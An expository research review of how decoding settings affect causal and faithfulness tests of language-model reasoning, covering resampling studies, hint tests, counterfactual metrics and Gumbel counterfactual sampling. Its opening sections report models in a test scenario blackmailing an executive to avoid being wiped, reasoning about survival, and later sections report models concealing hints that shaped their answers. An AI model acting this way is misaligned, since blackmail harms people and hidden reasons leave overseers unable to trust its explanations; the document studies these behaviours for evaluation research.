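*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied resampling to a case where a model's reasoning contains an obvious motive. In the scenario, designed by other researchers, the model plays Alex, an assistant with access to a company's emails. Alex reads that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will wipe it at five o'clock that day, and that he is desperate to hide an affair. Some models then threaten to expose the affair unless he cancels the wipe, and their reasoning often includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival."

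They ran four reasoning models: two from the Qwen family, a Llama-based Nemotron model and DeepSeek-R1. For each model they collected 20 chains of thought that had ended in blackmail, and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance of the wipe to explicit blackmail. It also labelled the sentences by function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage over Johnson, making a plan or asserting the importance of survival.

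Deleting a sentence once was a poor test of its importance, because a model may write the same thing again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore regenerated the text repeatedly until the sentence's content stopped coming back, and called the number of attempts its resilience. They then measured importance using only the continuations in which the content never reappeared. All sentence types had looked about equally important before this correction, but planning sentences stood out once it was applied. Self-preservation sentences disappeared most easily, after roughly one to four attempts, and had almost no effect on the outcome.

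Macar and colleagues measured that effect as a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, with zero meaning they are identical. For self-preservation sentences it was about 0.001 to 0.003. By Pinsker's inequality, this means the sentences changed the probability of any outcome by at most 2 to 4 percentage points. Macar and colleagues suggest that these sentences are closer to rationalisations than to causes of the blackmail.

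All of their experiments used T = 0.7 with top-p at 0.95. *Thought Branches*, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that a single chain of thought is not enough to support causal claims and that researchers should study the distribution of possible chains. But that distribution depends on the decoding setting. Resilience, for example, has no useful meaning under greedy decoding, because the model would write the deleted sentence again on every attempt.

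Few studies of individual reasoning steps check a second decoding setting. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), which examines reasoning that continues after a model has committed to its answer, used greedy decoding for its main experiments and repeated two of them at T = 0.6. Accuracy stayed within 7 percentage points, and one model gave the same answer in all three samples on 93% of problems. The paper concludes that its finding doesn't depend on the decoding strategy. This is somewhat reassuring, but the steps that produce an answer could change a lot even when the answer stays the same.

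### Sentences the model could have written itself

Besides deleting a sentence, researchers can insert one and see whether the outcome changes. Macar and colleagues tried to deter blackmail by adding sentences to the reasoning that expressed thoughts such as doubt or ethical concern. Some of these sentences were off-policy, meaning that the model was unlikely to have written them at that point. The researchers wrote these by hand or copied them from other models or other runs of the same model. To get on-policy sentences, they sampled many continuations from the model at that point and kept those that expressed the desired thought.

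Off-policy sentences changed the blackmail rate very little on average, while on-policy sentences had much larger effects and some eliminated blackmail entirely. The same sentence in the same place has the same effect whether the model sampled it or a researcher typed it, so the difference must come from which sentences each method supplies. A generic "Actually, I'm not sure about this" can have little effect on the model's later reasoning, whereas a doubt that arises from the preceding argument tends to address the plan being considered.

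The immediate effects were less clear. In the blackmail scenario, 67% of on-policy insertions changed the model's plan in the next few lines, compared with 62% to 65% of off-policy ones. On mathematics problems, handwritten sentences changed the plan 65% of the time, compared with 55% for on-policy ones. So unnatural insertions can make a thought seem less influential than it is, but not in every domain.

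Whether a sentence counts as on-policy depends on the decoding setting as well as the model. If an expression of doubt has a 3% chance of coming next at T = 1, a researcher can collect it by sampling. At a low temperature, or with a strict top-p, it may never appear. Under greedy decoding, only one continuation is on-policy.

### How a hint builds up

A consideration can also influence reasoning without appearing in it. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. Researchers often use hints like this to test faithfulness. They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without, then selected 40 on which the hint made the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

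They then cut off each chain of thought after each sentence in turn, pasted the fragment after a version of the question with no hint, and generated 100 continuations from it. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the fragments got longer, and the rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small decisions about what to recall, how to phrase it and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint.

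The rising curve is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers selected chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer, and almost any reasoning that ends in a given answer will make that answer more likely as more of the reasoning is pasted in. Isolating the hint's contribution would require comparing these curves with those for unhinted reasoning that reached the same answer. The figure for "Wait" is stronger evidence because it compares reasoning with and without the hint.

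Another of their experiments resembles the refund example with two openings. The researchers had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job, and varied only the candidate's name to suggest different genders and ethnicities. They generated 500 chains of thought for each version of eight CVs and grouped similar sentences together. Sentences that appeared more often for Black women than for White men tended to raise the chance of an interview, though the correlation was modest (0.25). In a separate regression analysis, the choice of sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision. A regression can't establish causation alone, but the result fits the idea that the name acted mostly by changing what the model wrote.

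Many small effects on individual reasoning steps can add up to a large effect on the answer. Suppose the refund assistant's reasoning has 101 steps. Each step favours either the customer or the policy, independently of the others, and the assistant approves the refund if most steps favour the customer. At T = 1, the bereavement raises each step's chance of favouring the customer from 49% to 51%, which raises the chance of approval from 42% to 58%. Undoing the bereavement's effect on any one step would lower the chance of approval by less than 0.2 percentage points. At T = 0.5, the bereavement raises the chance of approval from 34% to 66%, and under greedy decoding it switches all 101 steps from favouring the policy to favouring the customer.

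### When removing a sentence changes little

Deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning leaves the corresponding consideration in the prompt. In the blackmail study, however often the researchers removed "My primary goal is survival", the model could still respond to the emails about the wipe, so the study does not rule out self-preservation as the models' reason. In the shop, deleting "This customer is grieving" from the assistant's reasoning would likewise leave the death in the customer's message.

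In the hint experiment, the hint changed the model's answers although the selected chains of thought never mentioned it, so there was no sentence about it to delete. A test of the written reasoning alone would have found that the professor's opinion had no influence. Repeated regeneration deals with a thought that comes back in other words, but not with one that affects the answer without being written down. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that resampling also has trouble with back-ups, like the bereavement and the broken item.

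An effect can also be small because the outcome was already settled. All the chains of thought in the blackmail study had ended in blackmail, so a sentence near the end of one may have had little left to change. The reported divergences are smaller than chance alone would usually produce if blackmail were 50% likely, since two batches of 100 runs at that rate would show an average divergence of about 0.01. The low figures may therefore come largely from points where one outcome already dominated, although they could also reflect how the researchers pooled their counts.

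The importance of planning sentences also needs careful interpretation. If a model writes that it will email Johnson and threaten to expose his affair, removing that sentence should make blackmail less likely. But the plan is an early part of the blackmail and doesn't explain its purpose. Finding the sentence where a model commits itself helps establish when the outcome was decided, but not why the model chose it.

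The study does count against the narrower claim that writing about survival pushes these models towards blackmail in this scenario at T = 0.7. The result held for four models, and inserting self-preservation sentences also had almost no effect. Macar and colleagues present this as a null finding, not as definitive evidence about whether current models try to preserve themselves. They add that a model often has to write down its goals to use them in a complicated situation, which would make the lack of effect more informative. That argument is weaker if these models could have taken the threat of a wipe into account without writing about it.

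A more direct test would be to rewrite the emails so that nobody plans to wipe Alex but the affair remains, then compare how often the model resorts to blackmail under each version. This would measure the threat's full effect, whether or not it operates through the written reasoning. The result would still depend on the decoding setting, as it does for the two refund customers.

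## Do tests of a model's stated reasons depend on how the output was sampled?

Rewriting the emails could show whether the threat of a wipe makes blackmail more likely, but not whether the model's explanation would mention the threat. Tests of faithfulness establish whether a consideration changed the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. Decoding matters to both steps because the decoding rule selects both the answer and the words of the explanation.

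Researchers use "faithful" in two senses, which *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Camburu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes. An explanation has causal faithfulness if the answer depends on the written reasoning, and the resampling experiments measured this. It has explanatory faithfulness if it correctly describes what produced the answer, which is possible even for an explanation written after the answer. The tests below are mostly about explanatory faithfulness.

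### Inserting a word

Atanasova and colleagues introduced the counterfactual test in 2023. A tester runs the model on a question, inserts a word and runs the model on the edited question. If the top answer changes, the tester treats the word as relevant and judges the new explanation unfaithful if it leaves the word out. If the top answer stays the same, the tester doesn't count the case as faithful or unfaithful.

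Siegel and colleagues object that a model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question as its explanation, because the repeated question always includes the inserted word. They also object that the test treats relevance as yes or no. It counts a word as relevant if the word raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51%, but not if it raises it from 1% to 49%. The same problem arises with the two refund customers. At T = 1 the bereavement has a much bigger effect in the large-shift case, but the counterfactual test would check the explanation only in the near-tie case.

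Their replacement is the correlational counterfactual test. The tester records the probability of every possible answer before the insertion (P) and after it (Q), and measures the change as a total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ_x |P(x) - Q(x)|

With only two possible answers, this distance equals the size of the word's effect on the probability of either answer. The tester then records 1 if the new explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't, and repeats the procedure for many words and questions. The score is the correlation between the distances and the mentions. A model can no longer score well by repeating the question in its explanations, because a high score requires mentioning words with large effects more often than words with small ones.

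In one example, the model reads that four horses are pulling a carriage and has to judge the statement that the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" in the text moved the model's probabilities by a distance of 0.7, mostly towards "contradiction". The model's new explanation, that joyous horses are not scrawny, mentioned the inserted word, which had made a large difference.

Siegel and colleagues ran both tests on Llama 2, a family of models from 2023. These are the results for the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, when it answered first and explained afterwards:

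| Task | Unfaithful explanations (counterfactual test) | Correlation (correlational test) |
|---|---|---|
| ECQA: commonsense multiple choice | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| e-SNLI: does one sentence imply or contradict another? | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ComVE: which of two sentences defies common sense? | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA has the best result on the counterfactual test and the worst on the correlational one. Explanations for ECQA questions tend to repeat much of the question, so they mention inserted words whether or not the words made any difference.

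These correlations combine two decoding settings. The model wrote its answers and explanations greedily, while the distances come from recorded token probabilities, which normally describe sampling at T = 1. For the customer with the expensive item, the distance would be large (0.37), but the greedy answer would still be "Refuse", so the model would explain a refusal, perhaps citing only that the return deadline passed months ago. That is a reasonable account of the refusal, but it would count in the test as omitting an important consideration.

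The temperature used for the probabilities can reverse the result. Suppose the assistant's explanations mention the bereavement for the customer with the expensive item but not for the near-tie customer. At T = 1, the distances are 0.37 for the first customer and 0.05 for the second, so the explanations mention the bereavement where it had the larger effect, and the correlation is +1. At T = 0.1, the distances are 0.007 and 0.46, and the correlation is -1. With only two cases, the correlation is always +1 or -1. A test with thousands of cases would change less, but anyone using a continuous measure still needs to state the temperature.

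### What the yes-or-no version loses

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 75 models from 13 families, with up to 72 billion parameters. The researchers ran every model at temperature zero "to avoid spurious changes". This is a sensible precaution because, at higher temperatures, a test that compared single samples would repeatedly find changes in the answer that the inserted word had not caused.

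Their paper also tests a simplified correlation, which replaces the distance with a 1 if the top answer changed and a 0 if it didn't. Across models, tasks and prompts, this yes-or-no version accounted for 92% of the variation in the continuous score, while the original counterfactual test accounted for only 9%. Both use the same yes-or-no measure of effect, so the original test's main defect seems to have been that it didn't measure how often explanations mention words that make no difference, a much bigger problem than ignoring the size of the change.

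This is limited evidence against making too much of the contrast between 49-to-51 and 1-to-49. The inserted words were random adjectives and adverbs, and the great majority hardly moved the probabilities. Some of the rest had decisive effects. For example, describing a building as "grayish" took one model from 99.8% "neutral" to 93.8% "entailment", and its explanation didn't mention the word. A yes-or-no measure loses little when most effects are either tiny or overwhelming. A consideration that people would expect to carry some weight, such as a bereavement, may more often have an intermediate effect. The 92% also comes from scores averaged over thousands of insertions, which can agree closely even if the two measures disagree about many individual cases.

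Another weakness of the correlation is that it depends on what share of the inserted words matter. Suppose a model's explanations mention 80% of the words that change its answer and 20% of those that don't. If half of all the words change the answer, the yes-or-no correlation is 0.6. If one in a hundred does, it falls to 0.15, although the explanations are just as informative. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the top answer of the largest Qwen model. Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a measure that doesn't depend on this share. They ask for explanations of different lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive, and measure how well mentions separate the words that matter from those that don't. Larger models did better on this measure and on all the others. Siegel and colleagues warn that these were commonsense tasks, where a plausible explanation is usually also the true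 one, so the results may be too optimistic about cases in which a model has an incentive to conceal its real reasons.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, compared measures by testing them on pairs of explanations, one faithful and one not, which they produced by editing models' stored knowledge. Continuous measures were generally better than yes-or-no ones at telling the two apart, but they could be sensitive to noise and to the choice of model. This fits with the 92% figure, since the size of an effect can help in judging a single explanation even if it hardly changes a model's average score.

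*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026) still scores self-explanations by whether the edits they propose change the model's own prediction. It found that this flip rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Suppose the refund assistant denied a refund for the expensive item and said that a bereavement would have changed its decision. Under greedy decoding, this explanation would fail the test because the answer would still be "Refuse", even though adding the bereavement would make approval far more likely at T = 1.

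### Hint tests of reasoning models

Tests of reasoning models often replace the inserted word with a hint, such as the professor's opinion in Macar and colleagues' experiment or a line of metadata that looks like an answer key. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the tester checks whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. The best-known results are from Chen and colleagues (2025), as reported in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). When a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

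Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 70% of the cases where it had changed their answer, with rates from 40% to 90% across models. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compares the reasoning in the same runs with the final response shown to the user. Words related to the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55% of cases and only in the final response in 0.5%.

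Two other papers tested smaller sets of models. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) used three small models to argue that leaving out a hint doesn't make an explanation unfaithful.

| Study | Decoding | Runs per question | When the hint counts as used |
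|---|---|---|---|
| Young, *Lie to Me* | T = 0, fixed seed | One without a hint, one with each hint | The answer changes to the hinted one |
| Young, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* | Same runs | Same runs | The answer is the hinted wrong one |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95 for reasoning models, greedy for the others | With and without each hint, number not given | The answer changes to the hinted one, with a correction for random changes |
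| Zaman and Srivastava, main test | Greedy | One without a hint, one with each hint | The answer changes to the hinted one |
| Zaman and Srivastava, repeated sampling | Each model's default sampling settings | 128 | The sampled answer changes to the hinted one |

In *Lie to Me*, 10,276 of the 35,856 hinted runs (29%) met the greedy flip criterion. The other 71% do not affect the reported rate of acknowledgement. The hint may have done nothing in many of these runs, but they also include any in which it made the hinted answer much more likely but not the most likely, and any in which the model had already chosen that answer and the hint only reinforced the choice.

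The runs that remain are not a random selection either, because even a small effect from the hint can flip the answer when two answers were nearly tied. Suppose half of the questions in a test are near-tie cases, where the model acknowledges the hint in 10% of the responses that follow it. The other half are large-shift cases, where it does so in 80%. Different tests can then report different rates, each correct for the questions it keeps. A greedy test finds flips only in the near-tie cases and reports 10%. A test at T = 1 that requires the hint to raise its answer's probability by at least 10 percentage points, the threshold Macar and colleagues used in their hint experiment, keeps only the large-shift cases and reports 80%.

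Temperature zero doesn't remove every accidental switch. Adding a hint changes the text that the model reads, and even a small change can alter the course of a long greedy chain of thought, regardless of the hint's content. Commercial servers also introduce small numerical differences, and Young, who ran the models through OpenRouter, notes that exact reproducibility can't be guaranteed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues correct for accidental switches using a method from Chen and colleagues. If chance can explain a quarter of the switches to the hinted answer, and the model acknowledges the hint in 30% of all switches, the corrected score is 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40. The correction applies to the average, so it doesn't identify which switches were accidental.

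Lewis-Lim and colleagues use different decoding settings for the different kinds of model they compare. On hard science questions with a professor's hint, the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 0.11 under greedy decoding, while the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 0.41 at T = 0.6. The difference could come from the training, the decoding or both. Sampling alone doesn't guarantee a high score, since a small distilled model, which learned to reason from a stronger model's output, scored 0.00 and 0.02 with metadata hints at the same T = 0.6. The large gap between chat and reasoning models probably reflects their training, but running the chat models at T = 0.6 as well would have settled the matter with little extra compute.

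Measurement choices other than decoding also matter. Young's 70% comes from using Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A combination of keyword rules and three other language models gave 83% for the same transcripts. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test and 39% in Chen and colleagues', a gap that Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Because the studies differ in so many ways, we can't tell how much of a gap is due to temperature by comparing their published rates, and would need a test that changed only the temperature.

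### One temperature check

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* comes close to such a test by comparing when a model settles on its answer with when its written reasoning states that answer. At each step, the researchers estimate the correct answer's probability from the model's internal values, and they count the model as committed if the estimate is above 0.3. They then check whether the reasoning has already stated the answer. Commitment and text agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, and most mismatches came from reasoning that continued after the estimate had stopped changing.

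All of these measurements used greedy decoding. When the researchers repeated two of the experiments at T = 0.6, they compared accuracy, reasoning length and how often a model's answers agreed. They did not report step-by-step agreement at that temperature, even though the question was whether that agreement was stable.

Accuracy and consistent answers don't show how often a model's written reasoning matches the answer it is committed to at each step. Suppose a model is committed to the right answer from the first step of a ten-step chain. Its text and commitment agree on nine of the ten steps if the text first states the answer at step 2, but on only two if the text first states it at step 9. A change of temperature could move a model from one pattern to the other while every answer stayed correct.

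A small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 was 93% consistent on a planning task called ProsQA, which the paper interprets as further support for early commitment. But reliable reasoning would also produce consistent answers. In the paper's own results, accuracy on ProsQA is near zero when models answer directly and above 94% when they reason first, which makes this alternative hard to dismiss. It remains untested whether the explanations are equally faithful under greedy decoding and at T = 0.6.

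### The chance of mentioning a reason

When outputs are sampled, a model may mention a consideration in one run and omit it in the next. Suppose that after approving a refund, the assistant has a 30% chance at T = 1 of mentioning the bereavement, and otherwise talks only about the item. If a single token decides this, the chance of a mention is 16% at T = 0.5, 40% at T = 2, and zero under greedy decoding. Someone testing with greedy decoding would conclude that the assistant never gives the bereavement as a reason, or that it always does if the probability at T = 1 were 70%. These errors may partly cancel out over many different questions.

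Zaman and Srivastava measured this variation directly in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* In their greedy test, at least 80% of the responses that switched to the hinted answer failed to acknowledge the hint. They then generated 128 responses to each hinted question and kept those that switched to the hinted answer. From these they calculated the chance that at least one of k responses would acknowledge the hint, a measure they call faithful@k. If n responses switched and c of them acknowledged the hint, then for that question:

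faithful@k = 1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With a professor's hint, gemma-3-4b-it reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while two Llama models rose but stayed below 0.5. With metadata hints, or with black squares marking the suggested answer, increasing k made little difference.

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. They argue that a short explanation can't include everything, so a hint the model omits from one response may appear in another. The results show that a single greedy response isn't enough to tell whether the model never acknowledges a hint or does so occasionally. But faithful@16 can be high even when few individual responses acknowledge the hint. If each response had an independent 13% chance of acknowledging it, the chance of at least one acknowledgement in 16 would be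 89%. The rate per response matters more to someone who receives only one explanation from the refund assistant, since they get little benefit from the others it might have written.

Errors in classifying the responses also accumulate over repeated attempts. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model as the judge and compared its classifications with their own reading of 100 responses. The judge wrongly found an acknowledgement in 11% of the responses that had none. If such errors were independent, at least one would occur in 85% of sets of 16 responses, even for a model that never acknowledged the hint. The nearly flat results for metadata and black squares suggest that these errors were rarer with those hints, and the judge also missed more than two thirds of the genuine acknowledgements. Even so, the rise to 0.9 is weaker evidence than it first appears.

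Their paper also makes an argument that doesn't depend on counting mentions. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint, but that didn't acknowledge the hint, and placed it after the question with the hint removed. When the hint was the professor's opinion, adding this reasoning raised the probability of the hinted answer in every model and task they tested. The result matches that of a similar experiment by Macar and colleagues, and it is a reason to call the reasoning causally faithful. But a reader still can't learn from the explanation that the professor's opinion mattered.

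Testing how faithful an assistant's explanations are requires measuring both how much a consideration changes the probability of an answer and how often explanations of that answer mention it, at the same decoding setting. Greedy decoding shows only whether the consideration changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it.

### Can a model report its own temperature?

If the truth of an explanation depends on the decoding setting, it would help if the model's explanation could account for that setting. Temperature acts on logits the model has already computed, so the model has no direct access to the value unless the prompt includes it. The model could still use any evidence of the temperature in the text it has already produced.

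Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, tested whether Gemini Pro 1.0, an early Google model, could report its own temperature. When they simply asked it to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At T = 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low" because the sentence was plain and factual. At T = 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains and answered "high".

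Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. The temperature reports qualify because the temperature affected the sentence's style and the model inferred the temperature from that style. They contrast this with a newer Gemini model's account of how it wrote a poem, which included reading the poem aloud several times, something it had no means of doing. They use the elephant sentences to illustrate the concept and did not measure how accurate the reports were, though they note that the reports were sometimes wrong.

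*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) repeated the test with more prompts and temperatures, and found that the prompt easily skewed models' reports of their own temperature. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, models often reported a high temperature even though the real one was low. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from the prompt and the text. The paper argues that introspection requires some advantage over an outside observer, and that these reports show none.

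The two papers disagree mainly about what should count as introspection. On either view, the model judges the temperature from evidence that any reader of the text could use, and a short answer contains very little of it. If the customer with the expensive item didn't mention a bereavement, "Approve" would be about eleven times as likely at T = 2 as at T = 1, so seeing it would be some evidence of a high temperature. "Refuse" would be likely at both temperatures, so it would reveal almost nothing. An assistant asked why it refused therefore has little basis for judging whether its explanation would also hold at another temperature, although the operator can look up the setting.

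## Would this particular output have been different without the consideration?

Suppose the refund assistant samples at T = 1, reads a message that mentions a bereavement, and approves the refund. The operator might claim that mentioning a bereavement makes approval more likely, or that the assistant approved this request because the customer mentioned a bereavement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) distinguishes type-causal claims, which are about kinds of events, from singular claims, which are about one particular event causing another.

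The probability effect measures the type-causal claim but doesn't settle the singular one. Out of a thousand messages like the near-tie customer's, the assistant approves about 525 if they mention the bereavement and about 475 if they don't. The operator can't tell from these figures whether a given approval is one of the extra 50, or whether that question even has an answer.

Deleting the sentence about the death can also test the claim about this particular output, but when the output is sampled, the result depends on whether the random draw stays the same.

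### Keeping the same draw

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, independently developed ways to change the prompt or the model while keeping the draw. Both use a sampler based on the Gumbel-max trick. For each token, the software draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and converts it into a noise value, g = -ln(-ln u). It adds this noise to the token's logit divided by T, and picks the token with the highest total:

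choice = the token i with the largest z_i/T + g_i

This noise follows a Gumbel distribution, so each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. From the outputs alone, a user couldn't distinguish this sampler from one that picks a random point on a line divided among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

Suppose u is 0.8 for "Approve" and 0.4 for "Refuse", which gives noise of 1.50 and 0.09. If "Refuse" has a logit of 0, the logit of "Approve" equals the margin. At T = 1, the totals are:

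| Case | "Approve" | "Refuse" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie, with bereavement | 0.1 + 1.50 = 1.60 | 0.09 | Approve |
| Near-tie, without | -0.1 + 1.50 = 1.40 | 0.09 | Approve |
| Large-shift, with bereavement | -0.5 + 1.50 = 1.00 | 0.09 | Approve |
| Large-shift, without | -5 + 1.50 = -3.50 | 0.09 | Refuse |

With this draw, the assistant would have approved the near-tie request anyway, but it would have refused the large-shift request without the bereavement.

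A shop that records its draws can get a definite answer like this for every request. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each step, which is enough to recreate the noise. If the shop has kept only the text, many different draws could have produced it. Ravfogel and colleagues sample from those draws. They draw a total (logit plus noise) for the token that won, draw a lower total for every other token, and then subtract the logits to leave the noise. Repeating this gives a probability that the output would have been different, instead of a yes or no.

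With two tokens, the probability has a simple formula. Any draw that produces an approval without the bereavement also produces one with it, because the bereavement only raises the total for "Approve". Among approvals with the bereavement, the share that would have been refusals without it is therefore:

1 - P(Approve without) / P(Approve with)

Given that the assistant approved, the estimated chance that it would not have approved without the bereavement is about 9.5% in the near-tie case and 98.2% in the large-shift case. In the near-tie case, seeing the approval raises the estimated chance that the assistant would have approved without the bereavement from 47.5% to 90.5%. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always raises the probability of the observed token in this way.

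### Running the model again

Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, defends the much simpler method of changing the prompt and rerunning the model with a new draw. Under this method, the chance that the assistant would have refused is its ordinary refusal rate without the bereavement in the prompt, which is 52.5% in the near-tie case and 99.3% in the large-shift case.

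Beckers treats the model's probabilities as real chances, not as a reflection of our ignorance of a hidden random draw. On this view, the output for one prompt provides no information about what the model would have produced for another. Beckers proves this for language models because each new token depends on all the text before it, so changing the prompt changes the conditions for every token that follows.

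The table gives the chance that an approval with the bereavement would have been a refusal without it.

| Decoding | Near-tie, same draw | Near-tie, rerun | Large-shift, same draw | Large-shift, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 100% | never approves | never approves |
| T = 0.1 | 63.2% | 73.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| T = 0.5 | 18.1% | 55.0% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| T = 1 | 9.5% | 52.5% | 98.2% | 99.3% |
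| T = 2 | 4.9% | 51.25% | 82.7% | 92.4% |

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so methods that keep the original draw and methods that replace it give the same answer. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for methods of explaining models, uses deterministic decoding because the sampling noise could not otherwise be held fixed. This keeps sampling noise out of its comparisons, but they describe only deterministic outputs.

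The bereavement can make little difference to the approval rate and still be the reason for a particular approval. In the large-shift columns at T = 0.1, the bereavement hardly changes how often the assistant approves. But on the rare occasions when the assistant does approve, it would almost certainly have refused without the bereavement.

### What the rates leave open

A rerun can change the output through sampling alone. If the operator reran the near-tie request with the bereavement still in it, the assistant would refuse 47.5% of the time, so removing the bereavement doesn't cause most of the 52.5% refusal rate without it. If the operator deletes only a comma and the logits stay the same, a rerun still gives a 47.5% chance that the approval would have been a refusal, while reusing the original random draw gives zero. Zero is the better answer if the customer wants to know whether the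 comma mattered.

The rerun method gives a similarly odd result for refusals. Suppose the assistant refuses the near-tie request even though the request mentions the bereavement. According to the method, there is a 47.5% chance that the assistant would have approved if the customer had left the bereavement out, although mentioning it can only help.

A different problem with the same-draw method is that its result depends on how the sampler uses its random numbers. Suppose a sampler picks a random point on a line from 0 to 1 and always puts "Approve" first. In the near-tie case, it approves below 0.525 with the bereavement and below 0.475 without it, so again 9.5% of the approvals would have been refusals without the bereavement. But if the sampler puts the more probable token first, "Approve" covers the line up to 0.525 with the bereavement, and "Refuse" covers that same part without it.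 Every draw that produced an approval would then have produced a refusal, so the figure is 100%. Both samplers approve equally often, so counting their answers could not distinguish them.

Oberst and Sontag (2019) described this problem in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, which introduced the Gumbel method to study what would have happened to patients under different treatment. They proposed a condition called counterfactual stability, under which another outcome can replace the observed one only if its probability has risen by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. They acknowledged that data can't test such assumptions. Every sampler that meets the condition gives the 9.5% figure when there are two possible outcomes, but such samplers can give different figures when there are three or more.

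The approval rates still limit the probability that an approval depended on the bereavement. Among samplers that match the stated rates, that probability could be anywhere from 9.5% to 100% in the near-tie case, but only from 98.2% to 100% in the large-shift case. The operator can therefore say, without choosing between samplers, that the large-shift approval very probably depended on the bereavement. For the near-tie approval, the answer depends almost entirely on which sampler was used.

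### Beckers's objections

Beckers argues that the same-draw method interprets a language model neither literally nor as its makers intended. Taken literally, a model includes its random number generator, whose seed might be the time of the run. The answer it would have given to another prompt might then depend on whether it was run on Tuesday or Wednesday. The intended interpretation ignores such details and treats the probabilities as basic. The Gumbel method keeps a hidden draw but replaces the sampler with a more convenient one, and assumes that this leaves the model unchanged.

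The method is also less practical than rerunning the prompt, because it requires control of the sampler, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. Beckers adds that stability is unhelpful for counterfactual explanation, which looks for a small change in the prompt that changes the output a lot. A method that favours outputs close to the original makes such changes harder to find.

Beckers argues that even someone who wants stability doesn't need the Gumbel method, which adds assumptions of its own. In an example with three outcomes, the method gives the two remaining outcomes chances of 35% and 65%, although their ordinary probabilities are 40% and 60% and stability gives no reason to change them. Beckers instead proposes excluding the outcomes that are incompatible with stability and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

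This alternative gives the wrong refusal rate in the refund example. If the assistant approved the near-tie request with the bereavement, stability excludes nothing, so the chance of refusal without it is 52.5%, as on a plain rerun. If the assistant refused with the bereavement, stability excludes approval, so refusal without it is certain. Averaged over both outcomes, stability implies that the assistant would have refused 75% of such requests without the bereavement. Its actual refusal rate without it is 52.5%, which both the same-draw method and plain reruns reproduce. This mismatch doesn't contradict Beckers, who offers the restriction as a tool for particular purposes, but the restriction would be a poor way to audit refunds.

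Neither group seems to have replied to Beckers directly, though their papers anticipate some of the objections. Chatzi and colleagues accept that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application, and they test a sampler that lacks it. Ravfogel and colleagues accept that other mechanisms are possible, but defend theirs by appealing to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of human choice, in which each option has a fixed score plus independent noise. With more than two options, Gumbel noise is the only kind that makes this model match the softmax. That is a good reason to prefer Gumbel noise to other additive noise, but it doesn't show that a deployed sampler works by adding noise.

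### Uses of a fixed draw

Keeping the draw is useful even if it doesn't reveal what would have happened in a particular case, because it removes much of the random variation between two runs without changing the average effect. In the near-tie case, if both runs in each pair share their noise, an operator can measure the 5-point effect just as precisely with about a tenth as many pairs. Beckers mentions later work by members of Chatzi's group that uses this advantage to compare models with fewer samples.

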